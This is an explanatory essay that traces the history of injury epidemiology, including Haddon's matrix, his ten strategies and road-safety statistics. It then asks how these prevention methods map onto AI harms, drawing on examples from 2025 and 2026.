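# Can AI harms be managed with the incremental methods of injury prevention?

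## What is injury epidemiology?

Injury epidemiology is the study of injuries in populations, by person, time, place and cause, in order to reduce them. It covers road crashes, burns, falls, drownings and poisonings. Its approach comes from the study of infectious disease. Researchers count the cases, look for what they have in common, change a product or a place, and count again. Injuries are the leading cause of death among Americans aged 1 to 44. Unintentional injury and violence kill nearly 180,000 people a year in the United States, according to *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*, a history of the field by Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

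Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI), such as driverless car crashes, closely resemble the injuries that the field already handles, but others do not. Whether the same methods can manage AI harms depends on what those methods are and what they require to work.

### Accidents as bad luck

According to Sleet and colleagues, many public health officials in the first half of the twentieth century thought injuries could not be studied scientifically because nobody could predict or control them. Still, the National Safety Council, founded in 1913, collected data, and in 1923 Julian Harvey proposed the "three Es" of education, engineering and enforcement. But progress came largely by trial and error, and nobody had a framework to explain how such measures reduced injuries.

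The word "accident" was part of the problem. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, objected to its "connotations of fate, chance, and unexpectedness". They argued that injuries follow predictably from particular combinations of people and surroundings, and are no more unexpected than most diseases. Susan Baker was a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University. William Haddon, the physician who did the most to shape the field, had been the first head of the federal road safety agency and by 1974 ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

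The other common explanation was carelessness. Baker and Haddon describe a driver who fails to see a car coming from the right at an intersection. People will probably blame the driver, even though buildings near the corner block the view and most cars of the time gave drivers a narrow field of vision. Explaining a crash as bad luck or carelessness gave no one a reason to change the corner or the car.

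### What falls from great heights showed

In 1917, while training as a military pilot, Hugh De Haven was the only survivor of a mid-air collision. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, records that people then thought aircraft accidents unsurvivable and attributed any survival to chance. De Haven doubted this. He spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of other casualties, and came to believe that engineers could have removed many of the causes of death with enough crash data. After years as an inventor, he began his own studies. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, looked at head injuries in hospital patients who had fallen, and clipped newspaper stories about people who had survived falls from great heights.

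De Haven's 1942 paper in the journal *War Medicine* examined survivors of falls from 50 to 150 feet. For eight falls, he calculated the forces on the body and compared them with the injuries. One survivor, a 27-year-old woman, broke through a pine-board roof and landed on her head at 40 miles per hour. According to Madhavan's *Applied Minds*, she survived with a torn scalp, scrapes along her back and a fractured vertebra in her neck. De Haven concluded that the body can briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across the body rather than along its length. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader quotes this conclusion in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*. He read the paper as a law student and credits it with laying the basis for the car safety campaign of the 1960s.

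When a body slows at a constant rate, its deceleration equals the square of its initial speed divided by twice its stopping distance. Someone moving at 50 miles per hour who stops within one inch experiences about 1,000 times the force of gravity. If the same stop takes six inches, the figure falls to about 170, which is within De Haven's limit. A few inches of yielding metal or padding can therefore determine whether a person survives an impact at the same speed.

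De Haven studied the eight survivors to learn what a body can withstand. A few well-measured cases were enough for that, though they could not show how often people survive such falls. Ramsey quotes New York's chief medical examiner objecting that no two humans were alike, so nobody could generalise about injury patterns from one person to the next. De Haven's group responded from Cornell University's medical college, where he directed a crash injury project from 1942. The group devised a standard form for reporting crashes and used it to gather enough cases to analyse systematically.

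De Haven's result moved attention from the crash to the injury. It may be possible to prevent deaths even in a collision that nobody could prevent. Some people objected that crashes were too rare for designers to consider. In response, Haddon estimated in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* that at least one in five American cars would eventually be in a crash in which someone was injured by hitting the car's interior.

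### Energy as the agent of injury

The field still lacked a general account of what injures people, an equivalent of germs in infectious disease. In 1949 John Gordon supplied part of one by showing that injuries behave much like infections, with local outbreaks, seasons, long-term trends, and differences between town and country and between rich and poor. Haddon went further in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, a 1980 survey of the field's ideas, where he argued that all known injury distributions are far from random. He anticipated a statistician's counterexample, the deaths by horse kick in the Prussian cavalry, which fit the pattern expected of rare, unconnected events. He replied that neither cavalry service nor contact with horses was randomly distributed among people.

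Haddon thought Gordon had misidentified the agent, which in epidemiology is whatever must act on the body for a particular kind of damage to occur. Gordon's examples were a glass-paneled door and a loose board, but cuts and falls also happen without them. The psychologist James Gibson identified the agent in 1961 when he wrote that living things are injured only through some exchange of energy, whether mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached essentially the same idea three months later without having read Gibson. He also included injuries that fit the idea less neatly. Water, carbon monoxide and cyanide injure by interfering with the body's normal exchange of energy, and frostbite comes from a lack of heat, much as scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C.

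With the agent settled, the rest of the vocabulary of infectious disease followed. Suppose a roofer swings a metal ladder into a power line:

- The host is the roofer, the person open to injury.
- The agent is electrical energy.
- The vehicle is the power line, the object that carries the energy. (When the carrier is alive, as with a venomous snake, epidemiologists call it a vector.)
- The environment is everything else that affects the outcome, such as the height of the wire, the wet ground and the habits of the building firm.

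Haddon insisted on distinguishing the agent from its carrier. He thought confusing them was like failing to tell the malaria parasite from the mosquito. The distinction is useful because each suggests a different place to intervene. A utility can insulate the power line, hang it out of reach or run it at a lower voltage, and none of these measures depends on how careful the roofer is. Haddon used electricity as an example of a hazard that society already controls almost entirely in this way, with fuses, shielding and circuit breakers. He complained that many people still assumed the solution for cars and guns was to change individual behaviour.

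### The Haddon matrix

Haddon drew up a table, now called the Haddon matrix, to help planners find such places to act. It crosses three phases (before, during and after the event) with human, vehicle and environmental factors. "Vehicle" again means the carrier of the energy, which need not be a car. In his 1980 paper, Haddon filled in the table for an industrial machine that can catch a worker's hand.

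| Phase | Human: the worker | Vehicle: the machine | Environment: the workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | Make workers better at avoiding injury | Shield the moving parts | Supervise better |
| During the event | Do not hire workers whose bodies injure easily | Stop the machine automatically and sound an alarm when it catches someone | Fit alarms that other people can set off |
| After the event | Teach workers what to do once injured | Fit an emergency release for a hand still caught in the stopped machine | Provide emergency care and rehabilitation |

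The entries in the first row all make it less likely that a hand will touch a moving part. A trained worker keeps clear of it, a shield makes contact difficult even for an untrained worker, and a supervisor can stop a dangerous habit before it causes an accident.

The second row covers what affects the amount of damage once the machine has already caught the hand. The entry on hiring sounds harsh today and seems misplaced, since hiring happens long before any accident. Haddon presumably put it here because a body's resistance matters only once the force arrives. The automatic stop limits how long the force acts. The alarm in the last column is for cases where the trapped worker cannot reach a switch but a colleague can.

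The third row covers the time after the machine has stopped, when the aim is to save what remains. The worker knows how to respond, the release frees the hand, and medical care limits the lasting disability. People easily neglect this row. Haddon noted in his earlier paper on road safety that American ambulance crews commonly did not have to know first aid.

Haddon added a row below the nine cells for results: the harm to people, equipment and surroundings, the costs of each, and a grand total. He meant planners to go through the table cell by cell, asking what they already spend on each, how well that spending works, what research is missing, and which measure would reduce the harm most for its cost.

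### The ten strategies

Haddon also worked on a second tool, which he considered in many respects the better one. He published a first version in 1970 under the title "On the Escape of Tigers", and it dealt only with damage from energy. By 1980 he had widened it to hazards of every kind. The ten strategies, each with one of his own examples, are these:

1. Prevent the creation of the hazard: do not produce plutonium.
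2. Reduce the amount of the hazard: put less lead in paint.
3. Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists: pasteurise milk.
4. Change the rate of release, or where the hazard goes: fit control rods in a reactor.
5. Separate people from the hazard in time or space: evacuate them.
6. Put a physical barrier between them: use childproof caps on poisons.
7. Change the hazard's basic qualities: plant roadside poles that break away when a car hits them.
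8. Make people or things more resistant: immunise.
9. Begin at once to counter the damage: dig out trapped miners.
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate: rebuild after an earthquake.

Haddon wrote that this list covers every measure, actual or theoretical, for reducing damage from any environmental hazard, and he counted weapons, microbes, oil spills and even governments that may wage war as hazards. This wider scope matters for AI because a fraud or a piece of bad medical advice passes no harmful energy to anyone's body, so a theory limited to energy would leave it out. Haddon's claim is easier to accept because categories as broad as "reduce the amount" fit almost anything, but a measure's place on the list is no evidence that anyone can carry it out or that it works. Haddon offered the analysis as an aid to thinking of options and warned that it gives no formula for specific cases.

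Haddon's list helps planners most with its first strategy, which is not to create the hazard. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, point out that this strategy makes planners ask whether a hazard that everyone takes for granted needs to exist at all. Their examples include all-terrain vehicles, certain handguns and cigarettes. Haddon applied the strategy even to plutonium. Refusing to make a material is drastic, but a society can do it before the material has killed anybody.

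### Active and passive protection

Protection of any kind on the list can also be passive, meaning it works without any action by the person protected, or active, meaning it needs such action. For example, purifying a city's water supply is passive, while telling every household to boil its water is active. Haddon introduced the terms in the early 1960s. He concluded from the record of public health agencies that measures work much less well when they need the public's continued cooperation.

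Seat belts and airbags were the test case at the time. A seat belt has to be fastened on every trip, whereas an airbag inflates by itself. Baker and Haddon therefore wanted airbags to be standard equipment, but carmakers resisted. The dispute was partly about engineering and partly about who should be responsible for protecting motorists. According to Haddon, manufacturers kept stressing the motorist's responsibility and denied that they were responsible for providing automatic protection. Many safeguards fall between fully automatic protection and protection that depends on the user. A childproof cap, for example, requires no action from the child, but an adult has to close the bottle.

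### Acting without a full account of causes

Two of Haddon's principles run against the common belief that one must first find the main cause of a problem and then attack it.

First, the priority given to a countermeasure need not match the importance of the cause it addresses. Baker and Haddon cite research in which between half and three-quarters of the drivers who apparently caused the crashes that killed them had been drinking. They still conclude that priority should go to whatever reduces losses most, whether or not it targets drinking. Airbags and good guardrails save lives in crashes caused by drunk drivers, and also in those caused by burst tyres, brake failures, icy roads or suicidal drivers.

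The second is that people can often reduce damage without knowing exactly what causes it. Pasteurisation makes milk safe even when nobody knows which germs were in it. When a chemical plant burns, officials can evacuate the neighbours before anyone has identified the fumes. Guards on machines and insulation on wires protect people whatever their reasons for touching them. In each case, though, someone knows roughly where the harm will come from and what will stop it. A dairy doesn't need to identify the germs, because heat kills the dangerous ones and all the milk passes through the dairy.

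### The menu and the incremental method

Haddon's ten strategies are options for dealing with a hazard, from forbidding it to caring for the victims, but they don't specify which to choose. The incremental method is a way of choosing among the options and improving them through experience. It involves counting the harms, trying a countermeasure, measuring its effect, adjusting it, and repeating the process. Practitioners treat the strategies and the method as separate tools. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* (2017), a guide that also covers the US Army's procedure for managing risk, lists the ten strategies and an "Injury Control Process" side by side.

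Baker and Haddon describe seat belt research from the early 1970s that shows the method in use. In one town with two television cables, researchers showed well-made seat belt messages to the viewers on one cable only. Belt use did not rise, which was useful to learn because a nationwide campaign would have cost some seven million dollars. Carmakers had meanwhile put a buzzer and a warning light into 1972 models, but these had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around them. The 1974 models were designed not to start until the people in front fastened their belts. Early counts found about half the drivers of these cars belted, against a quarter of drivers in other cars. That comparison is weaker evidence than the television experiment, since people who buy the newest cars may differ from other drivers, but the gap was large. Almost half the drivers of the 1974 models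 were still unprotected, which Baker and Haddon thought strengthened the case for airbags.

The method needs a supply of data, which the United States had begun to build. Every evening, 119 hospital emergency rooms, chosen to represent the country, reported the day's injuries involving consumer products, from lawnmowers to baby cribs, and officials used the results to set safety standards. Public health workers use the term "surveillance" for this continuous collection and analysis of data on harms. The method also takes time, because new models make up a small share of the cars on the road and even a successful safety device takes many years to protect most people. Finally, the method depends on proper evaluation, but Baker and Haddon complained that this was rare and that officials had mostly picked measures because they seemed reasonable.

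The incremental method and Haddon's menu can each work without the other. The safety campaigners of the 1920s used trial and error without a menu. A government that banned plutonium production would be applying the first item on Haddon's menu without any trial, relying on physics and foresight. De Haven's approach was somewhere in between, because he learned from real falls but needed only eight, and he used calculation to apply what he learned to car design. So if the incremental method failed for some AI harm, the menu might still be useful.

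Injury rates in the United States have fallen substantially since 1961, mostly for hazards that suit the method well. These hazards harm people often, in small numbers at a time, and in much the same way each year. Four kinds of failure fit that description to different degrees. Independent failures do not make one another more likely. For example, a burst tyre on one car does not make other cars less safe. Correlated failures tend to happen together because they share a cause, such as a defective part in every car of one model. Adaptive failures happen when the source of a hazard, or the people around it, respond to a safeguard by changing their behaviour, as drivers did when they found their way around the buzzer. A catastrophic failure is a single event whose harm is vast compared with the yearly total of ordinary harms.

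## How far did it cut deaths, and what made it work?

American roads offer the best test of the incremental method, because officials have long counted both deaths and miles driven. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 5.2 in 1960 to 1.1 in 2019 (Lu, 2021, *This is how car safety has improved over the past 60 years*). Epidemiologists call the miles "exposure", meaning how much people encounter a hazard. Americans drive so much more than they did in 1960 that the number of deaths alone would hide most of the improvement.

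In its latest estimate, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency that Haddon once led, puts traffic deaths from January to June 2026 at 16,750, or 1.02 per 100 million miles (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*, 2026). The rate usually rises in the second half of the year, so the full-year rate will probably be higher.

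But nearly all of the improvement happened more than a decade ago. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives a fatality rate of 1.08 for 2014 and 1.10 for 2025, with a peak of 1.38 in 2021. The rate for the first three months of 2026 was 0.99, slightly above the 0.98 for the same months in 2010 and 2011. The method's reputation in road safety therefore depends on the decline between the 1960s and about 2010.

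### Estimating the lives saved

The death rate alone does not show why it fell, so since 1975 NHTSA has evaluated safety devices one at a time to try to find out. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* combines the results into a single estimate for 1960 to 2012.

The first step is to measure how much each device reduces the risk of death. NHTSA's analysts usually compare cars of the same model built just before and just after the maker added the device, and adjust for other differences. Kahane then applies these percentages to a type of crash. Imagine 1,000 drivers who die in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 equipment and no belts:

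- Steering columns that absorb energy cut such deaths by 12.1%, which leaves 879.
- Lap and shoulder belts cut the remainder by 42%, which leaves 510.
- Airbags cut that by another 25.3%, which leaves 381.

Real crash records for modern cars contain only the 381 deaths, so Kahane runs the calculation backwards. If each device reduces deaths by a fraction *e*, then:

deaths without the devices = actual deaths ÷ [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)]

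Dividing 381 by 0.747, 0.58 and 0.879 gives back the 1,000. The difference, 619, is the number of lives saved. Kahane repeated this for every type of crash and every device with a statistically significant effect, and the total came to 613,501 lives, including 27,621 in 2012. NHTSA's newer *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that more than 860,000 deaths were prevented from 1968 to 2019. About 40,000 of those were in 2019, more than the number of people who died on the roads that year.

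The percentages are more reliable than the totals. Each comes from comparing similar cars, and follow-up studies found that the effects of belts, airbags and electronic stability control stayed about the same over time. The totals also require a guess about how people would have driven if cars had never improved. Kahane assumes they would have driven just as far and in the same way, but admits that they might not have. As deaths climbed towards 61,000 a year, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have stayed at home on weekend nights. The true number of lives saved is probably somewhat lower than his totals.

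Federal rules also don't account for all of the benefits, because carmakers fitted some equipment before the law required it. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, valued the benefits in money and attributed 63% of them to federal standards and 37% to voluntary adoption. All three wrote for NHTSA, so the agency was assessing its own rules. But some of the voluntary improvements also came from the incremental method. IIHS, the insurers' research institute that Haddon had run, started its own crash tests in 1995 to push designs beyond the federal minimum. It chose and developed each test by finding out which kinds of crash killed the most people.

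### How much of the decline came from safer vehicles

According to Kahane's figures, an occupant's risk of death, given the same driver, distance and roads, was 56% lower in the average vehicle of 2012 than in the average vehicle of 1960. If nothing else had changed, the death rate would have fallen from 5.2 per 100 million miles to about 2.3. It actually fell to 1.08 by 2014, a drop by a factor of about 4.8. Safer vehicles and more belt use explain a factor of 2.3 and everything else explains a factor of 2.1, so by this estimate vehicles and belts account for about half of the improvement. The split is approximate because the overall rate includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, while the 56% applies to people inside cars, vans and light trucks.

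"Everything else" includes better roads, campaigns against drunk driving, and improvements in ambulances and hospitals, all of which Kahane's model leaves out. Injury epidemiologists can claim some of the credit for these, since emergency care has its own row in the Haddon matrix. For example, NHTSA now supports ambulance crews giving patients blood before they reach hospital, and cites research in which this cut deaths among severely bleeding patients by 37%. Other changes had nothing to do with safety programmes. The large generation born after the Second World War began driving in the 1960s and then aged out of its most dangerous driving years. Deaths per mile had also fallen for decades before the first federal vehicle standards took effect in 1968.

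The first standards came seven years before NHTSA began its evaluations, so officials cannot have based them on those results. Designers already knew from physics and from work like De Haven's that a steering column should give way when a driver hits it. Kahane credits such columns with saving almost 80,000 lives. This success came mainly from analysis done in advance, which measurement later confirmed.

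Seat belts fit the incremental method better. They account for 329,715 of the lives saved in Kahane's total, more than half, but most of the benefit came long after carmakers had installed them because it was hard to get people to wear them. Baker and Haddon reported that television advertising had failed, and starter locks had worked on only about half of drivers. From 1978 to 1983 belt use declined, and the yearly number of lives saved by all vehicle technologies stayed near 4,000. States then passed laws requiring people to buckle up, and the yearly number rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, the fastest gain in the record. By 2012, 86% of people wore belts.

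This result counts against Haddon's preference for passive protection. In 2012 more than nine in ten cars and light trucks had airbags, which need no action from anyone, yet Kahane credits airbags with saving 2,930 lives that year and belts with saving 15,485. The split between devices depends partly on the order in which the model removes them, but that effect is too small to explain the gap. Haddon was right that persuasion alone would fail, but once the law required people to wear belts, an active measure saved more lives than a passive one.

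### Steel mills

Steel mills became safer decades before anyone spoke of injury epidemiology. According to the essay *How factories were made safe*, about 220 of every 100,000 full-time workers in the American iron and steel industry died on the job in 1907. In 2019 the rate was 26.3, almost 90% lower.

The effort to cut workplace deaths began with a count by Crystal Eastman, a reformer who investigated every fatal work accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, over the twelve months from July 1906. She found 526 deaths, 195 of them in steel mills. Cranes killed 42 of the steelworkers, railways in the steel yards killed 31, and explosions of hot metal killed 22. Eastman interviewed workers, foremen and bereaved families, and concluded that prevention depended mostly on the employer, which contradicted the usual explanation that the worker had been careless.

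A change in the law made employers act. Until then an injured worker had to sue, and only about one in eight who sued received anything. Mostly during the 1910s, the states adopted workers' compensation, which required employers to pay a fixed amount for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault. The cost of a death to a company rose from a few hundred dollars to a few thousand. Companies responded by hiring safety engineers, who enclosed moving parts and designed machines that would not start without their guards. They also studied the injury figures. One steel company found that workers in their first thirty days had accidents at twelve times the company average, which gave it a reason to train new employees.

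Between 1907 and 1939, injuries in steel fell from 80.8 to 9.7 per million hours worked. Deliberate safety work was only part of the reason. Workers also changed jobs less often and worked shorter weeks, and electric motors replaced the belts and shafts that used to catch people's clothing. The historian Mark Aldrich, whose work the essay draws on, allowed for turnover and hours and estimated that safety technology and practices reduced industrial injury rates by 3.7% a year from 1926 to 1945, or by about half over those years. The data are patchy, but this is close to the reduction that vehicle technology achieved on the roads.

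### Home accidents

The record is much weaker outside roads and factories. American deaths from accidents not involving motor vehicles fell only slightly, from 61,544 in 1941 to 59,058 in 1971, but the population grew by more than half, so the risk per person fell by over a third. Incomes and emergency medicine also improved greatly, however, and could account for much of that fall rather than safety programmes.

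Home safety received a fair amount of research. From 1948 to 1952, the W. K. Kellogg Foundation paid for accident prevention programmes in four American cities. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, the yearly death rate from home injuries fell from 27.1 per 100,000 residents at the start to 13.5 two years later. But a single community has few such deaths, so chance may explain some of the drop. At a conference in 1953, statisticians objected that nearly all the programmes had surveyed households that might not be typical. Researchers set most of the results aside and started collecting data again.

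The next study was far more careful. A University of Michigan team interviewed 2,500 randomly chosen families in Washtenaw County, using a 200-page manual of questions and codes. The team found that half the homes had stairs without handrails, and that families who reported accidents were more likely to have stoves with the controls at the back. These findings suggested obvious repairs and design changes, but the health department instead sent nurses with checklists to teach families to be careful. In a 120-day trial, accidents fell from 5.5 to 1.2 per person per year, but only 95 families took part and they kept the accident records themselves. Such programmes disappeared when the foundation's money ran out.

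Officials at the time regarded the home as private and treated safety there as a matter of education. The US Public Health Service published guides and advice, but it could not order a manufacturer to redesign a stove. Meanwhile, researchers kept revising their definitions and models. Each revision cast doubt on the earlier data and gave officials a reason to gather more before acting. This changed only after Congress passed the 1972 Consumer Product Safety Act, which created an agency that could set standards and recall dangerous goods.

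The home safety programmes never completed the incremental method's cycle, since they counted harms without changing much. That is a fair defence of the method, but the same thing could easily happen elsewhere, because the method gives researchers no authority to act on what they find and no rule for deciding when they have enough data to begin.

### Deaths that rose

Even on the roads, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists gained very little while total deaths fell. They accounted for fewer than 3,000 of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's estimate. By 2021, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists had reached a thirty-year high. Several other countries by then required new cars to have systems that reduce harm to pedestrians, but the United States did not.

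NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) reports that pedestrian deaths fell from 7,080 in 2024 to about 6,529 in 2025, while cyclist deaths rose by 4% to 1,148. The pedestrian toll remains below the 10,000 a year that Baker and Haddon reported in 1974. They blamed that toll on planners who considered the cost of separating people from traffic but ignored the cost of not separating them.

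Drug overdoses, which injury researchers count as poisonings, got far worse after illicit fentanyl spread through the drug supply. In the early 2020s they killed more than 100,000 Americans a year, over twice as many as road crashes.

### The conditions for success

Comparing the successes with the failures suggests that the incremental method works well under seven conditions. The harm should be frequent, countable, roughly independent from one case to the next, limited in size, slow to change, and survivable for society. Someone must also be able to impose the fix.

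Frequency matters because it takes many deaths to detect a small effect. Suppose *N* people die in cars without a device, and the device reduces deaths by a fraction *e*. In an equal number of cars with the device, (1 − *e*)*N* people die, so the expected difference is *eN*. If the deaths are independent, chance alone typically shifts this difference by about √((2 − *e*)*N*). The expected difference is at least twice that when *N* is at least 4(2 − *e*)/*e*². A belt that prevents 42% of deaths reaches this threshold after about 36 deaths in the unprotected group, but a steering column that prevents 12.1% needs more than 500. Enough deaths accumulate quickly for common devices and slowly for new ones. Stability control and curtain airbags were on sale by 2002, but NHTSA had to leave them out of its 2004 estimate because the cars had not spent enough time on the road.

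A harm needs a clear definition and a measure of exposure before it can be counted. NHTSA's database of fatal crashes includes every crash on a public road in which someone dies within 30 days, and another federal agency estimates the miles driven. Home accidents had nothing similar. As late as 1957, the main American safety bodies held a conference to define a home accident, because the existing systems did not specify where the home ended or how to count nonfatal injuries.

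Past cases can serve as a guide to future ones when the cases are independent. One driver's crash seldom makes another driver's crash more likely, so an average over thousands of crashes is informative. Airbags generally fit this pattern, and Kahane credits them with saving 42,856 lives by 2012. But a recall of potentially defective parts from one supplier, Takata, covered more than 63 million airbags, and nearly 16 million still needed replacing about six years after it began. An average over all airbags can look excellent even when many of them have the same defect.

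If each event is also small, yearly totals become steady enough to interpret. There were 36,640 road deaths in 2025. If each death were a separate event, chance would typically move that total by about 190, or half of one percent, so the 6.7% fall from the year before is very unlikely to be luck. Nightclub fires, by contrast, may kill hardly anyone for years before a single fire kills hundreds, so a run of quiet years gives little evidence that nightclubs are safe.

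The hazard must also change more slowly than the response to it. In 2012 every new car had stability control, but only a fifth of the cars on the road did. Such a delay is tolerable when a seat belt design that works in one decade works about as well in the next. But during the pandemic, the danger rose within months. There were 1.43 deaths per 100 million miles from April to June 2020, up from 1.09 a year earlier, and no new vehicle standard could have reached enough cars in time. Changes in machinery also often made early factory laws obsolete soon after legislators wrote them.

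Survivability is an easy condition to overlook because every case in the record meets it. After Allegheny County lost 526 workers in a year, there were still investigators to count the deaths, legislators to change the law and companies to fit the guards. The history of injury prevention cannot include a disaster that ended the society keeping the records, so the method's past successes are not evidence of how well it would work against one.

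Finally, someone needs the power to impose the fix. NHTSA could set standards for every new car sold in the country, and workers' compensation gave employers a financial reason to change their own factories. Nobody had comparable power over stairs and stoves in private homes. A country's standards also may not protect people abroad. Baker and Haddon noted that American companies could not sell children's nightclothes at home if they failed a flammability standard, but could export them to countries without a standard of their own.

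## How do Haddon's ten strategies translate to AI?

Haddon's strategies grew out of the idea that nearly all injuries come from some form of energy. AI harms have no such common agent. A driverless car injures people with mechanical energy, but a fake nude photograph, a wrong decision about someone's benefits and a chatbot's bad advice harm people without transferring energy to them. Planners therefore have to decide what a barrier should stop before they can put one in place.

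### Looking for the agent

AI offers three plausible candidates for the agent of injury:

- a harmful output, such as a text, an image or a risk score
- an action by an AI system, such as steering a car or deleting a file
- a capability, meaning something a system is able to do whether or not anyone has used it, such as finding flaws in software.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) provides a good range of cases to try them on. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 200 incidents from a public database and found six mechanisms by which AI causes harm. The last column of the table shows which candidate fits each case best.

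| Mechanism | One of Hoffmann's cases | Closest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer intends the harm | Apps that make fake nude images, mostly of women and girls | Output |
| Misuse: a user turns an ordinary tool to harm | Criminals use ChatGPT to write malicious software | Capability |
| Attack: someone subverts the AI system | An experiment shows that attackers could make a Tesla veer towards oncoming traffic | Action |
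| AI failure: the system makes errors | An Arkansas algorithm wrongly cuts disabled people's hours of home care | Output |
| Failure of human oversight: people do not catch the errors | Reviewers trust software that flags 97% of recorded English tests as suspicious, and people lose their visas | Output, then a human decision |
| Integration harm: a working system does not suit its setting | A gunshot detector sends Chicago police on so many calls that they reach other emergencies later | None |

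Treating a model's outputs as the hazard fits the most cases, and people can inspect outputs. But unlike a falling brick, a sentence has no fixed power to injure. Hoffmann notes that a safeguard against phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, will probably block some ordinary emails too, because the model lacks the context to recognise bad intentions. Harm can also come from a missing output, as when a chatbot fails to suggest a crisis line. Haddon met a similar difficulty with frostbite, which comes from a lack of heat. The Chicago detector is harder to fit in. It sent officers out about 70 times a day, and the time they spent on alerts would have delayed their response to other calls even if every alert had been correct.

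Focusing on an AI system's actions works well for driverless cars and for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, but it leaves out every case in which a person takes the last step. In the English test case, the software only flagged recordings. Two of the testing company's staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and the British government then cancelled the visas.

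Capability is the closest match to stored energy, such as water behind a dam, because developers can measure it before anyone gets hurt. But Hoffmann concludes that harm so far has been only weakly linked to capability. The Arkansas algorithm only turned a questionnaire into a number of hours, yet it got the number wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Hoffmann relies on examples rather than a calculated correlation, and we can't tell from past incidents what a much more capable system would make possible. The examples are still a good reason not to regulate by capability alone.

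The lack of a single agent is less of a problem than it may seem. Infectious diseases don't share one either. Cholera and malaria have different agents, and doctors fight each with methods suited to it. Planners can likewise treat the AI's capability as the agent in hacking, and its output as the agent when a chatbot harms someone in distress.

Haddon's strategies lose their common unit of measurement when applied to AI. Before anyone builds a car, an engineer can calculate the force on a driver's chest and compare it with the limits De Haven found, but nobody can calculate how much flattery a distressed person can withstand. For many AI harms, designers therefore have to learn the safe level from results, so they depend more on the incremental method than car designers did.

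Injury is also harder to define for AI. According to Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) in *Risk of What?*, safety engineers have traditionally dealt only with physical harm, partly because it is observable and measurable. They propose adding psychological harm but leaving out "systemic" harms such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy, which they think existing risk assessment methods cannot handle. Their rule, which has no counterpart in Haddon's work, would cover harm to the chatbot user but leave out much of the harm from a biased algorithm.

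### Two proposals from 2024

Wagner, Doerr and Schmit had already proposed applying four public health ideas to AI in *AI Governance* in 2024. One was harm reduction, the principle that a workable measure may be better than an ideal one that nobody can carry out. They used it to argue for starting with voluntary standards, because laws take too long to catch up with the technology. They also cited a review of 638 sets of voluntary AI rules, which identified 78 themes, none focused on public health. Their proposal drew on public health in general and did not use Haddon's work on injuries.

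Bernardi and co-authors came closer in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also from 2024. They sorted society's possible responses into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them, and remedying the damage. These correspond roughly to the before, during and after rows of the Haddon matrix. They argued that controlling which AI systems exist, and who has them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should also prepare to live with capable systems. In Haddon's terms, they wanted more attention to the later strategies on his list because they expected the earlier ones to weaken.

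### The ten strategies in 2025 and 2026

Most of the ten strategies now have at least one real example in AI.

1. Prevent the creation of the hazard. The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban took effect in December 2026.
2. Reduce the amount of the hazard. In October 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would give users under 18 less practical information about weapons, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.
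3. Prevent its release. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from the public and gave access only to selected organisations.
4. Change the rate of release, or where the hazard goes. In June 2026, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Slowing the training of new models would be another example.
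5. Separate people from the hazard in time or space. Parents can set "quiet hours" for a teenager's ChatGPT account, OpenAI explains.
6. Put a barrier between them. ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched in August 2026, filters sensitive content. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the filter is on by default and the teenager cannot turn it off. Haddon had physical barriers in mind, but the purpose is the same.
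7. Change the hazard's basic qualities. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company retrained its default model to respond more safely to people in distress.
8. Make people or things more resistant. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, which is something like immunising computers. People have no proven equivalent. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew little about AI relied on it more, while people who knew a lot distrusted it so much that their decisions became less accurate.
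9. Begin at once to counter the damage. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents a feature that can notify a friend or relative, whom an adult user has chosen in advance, when the user may be in danger.
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate. No AI measure clearly does this yet. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. Damages might help families afterwards, but a lawsuit is not a treatment programme.

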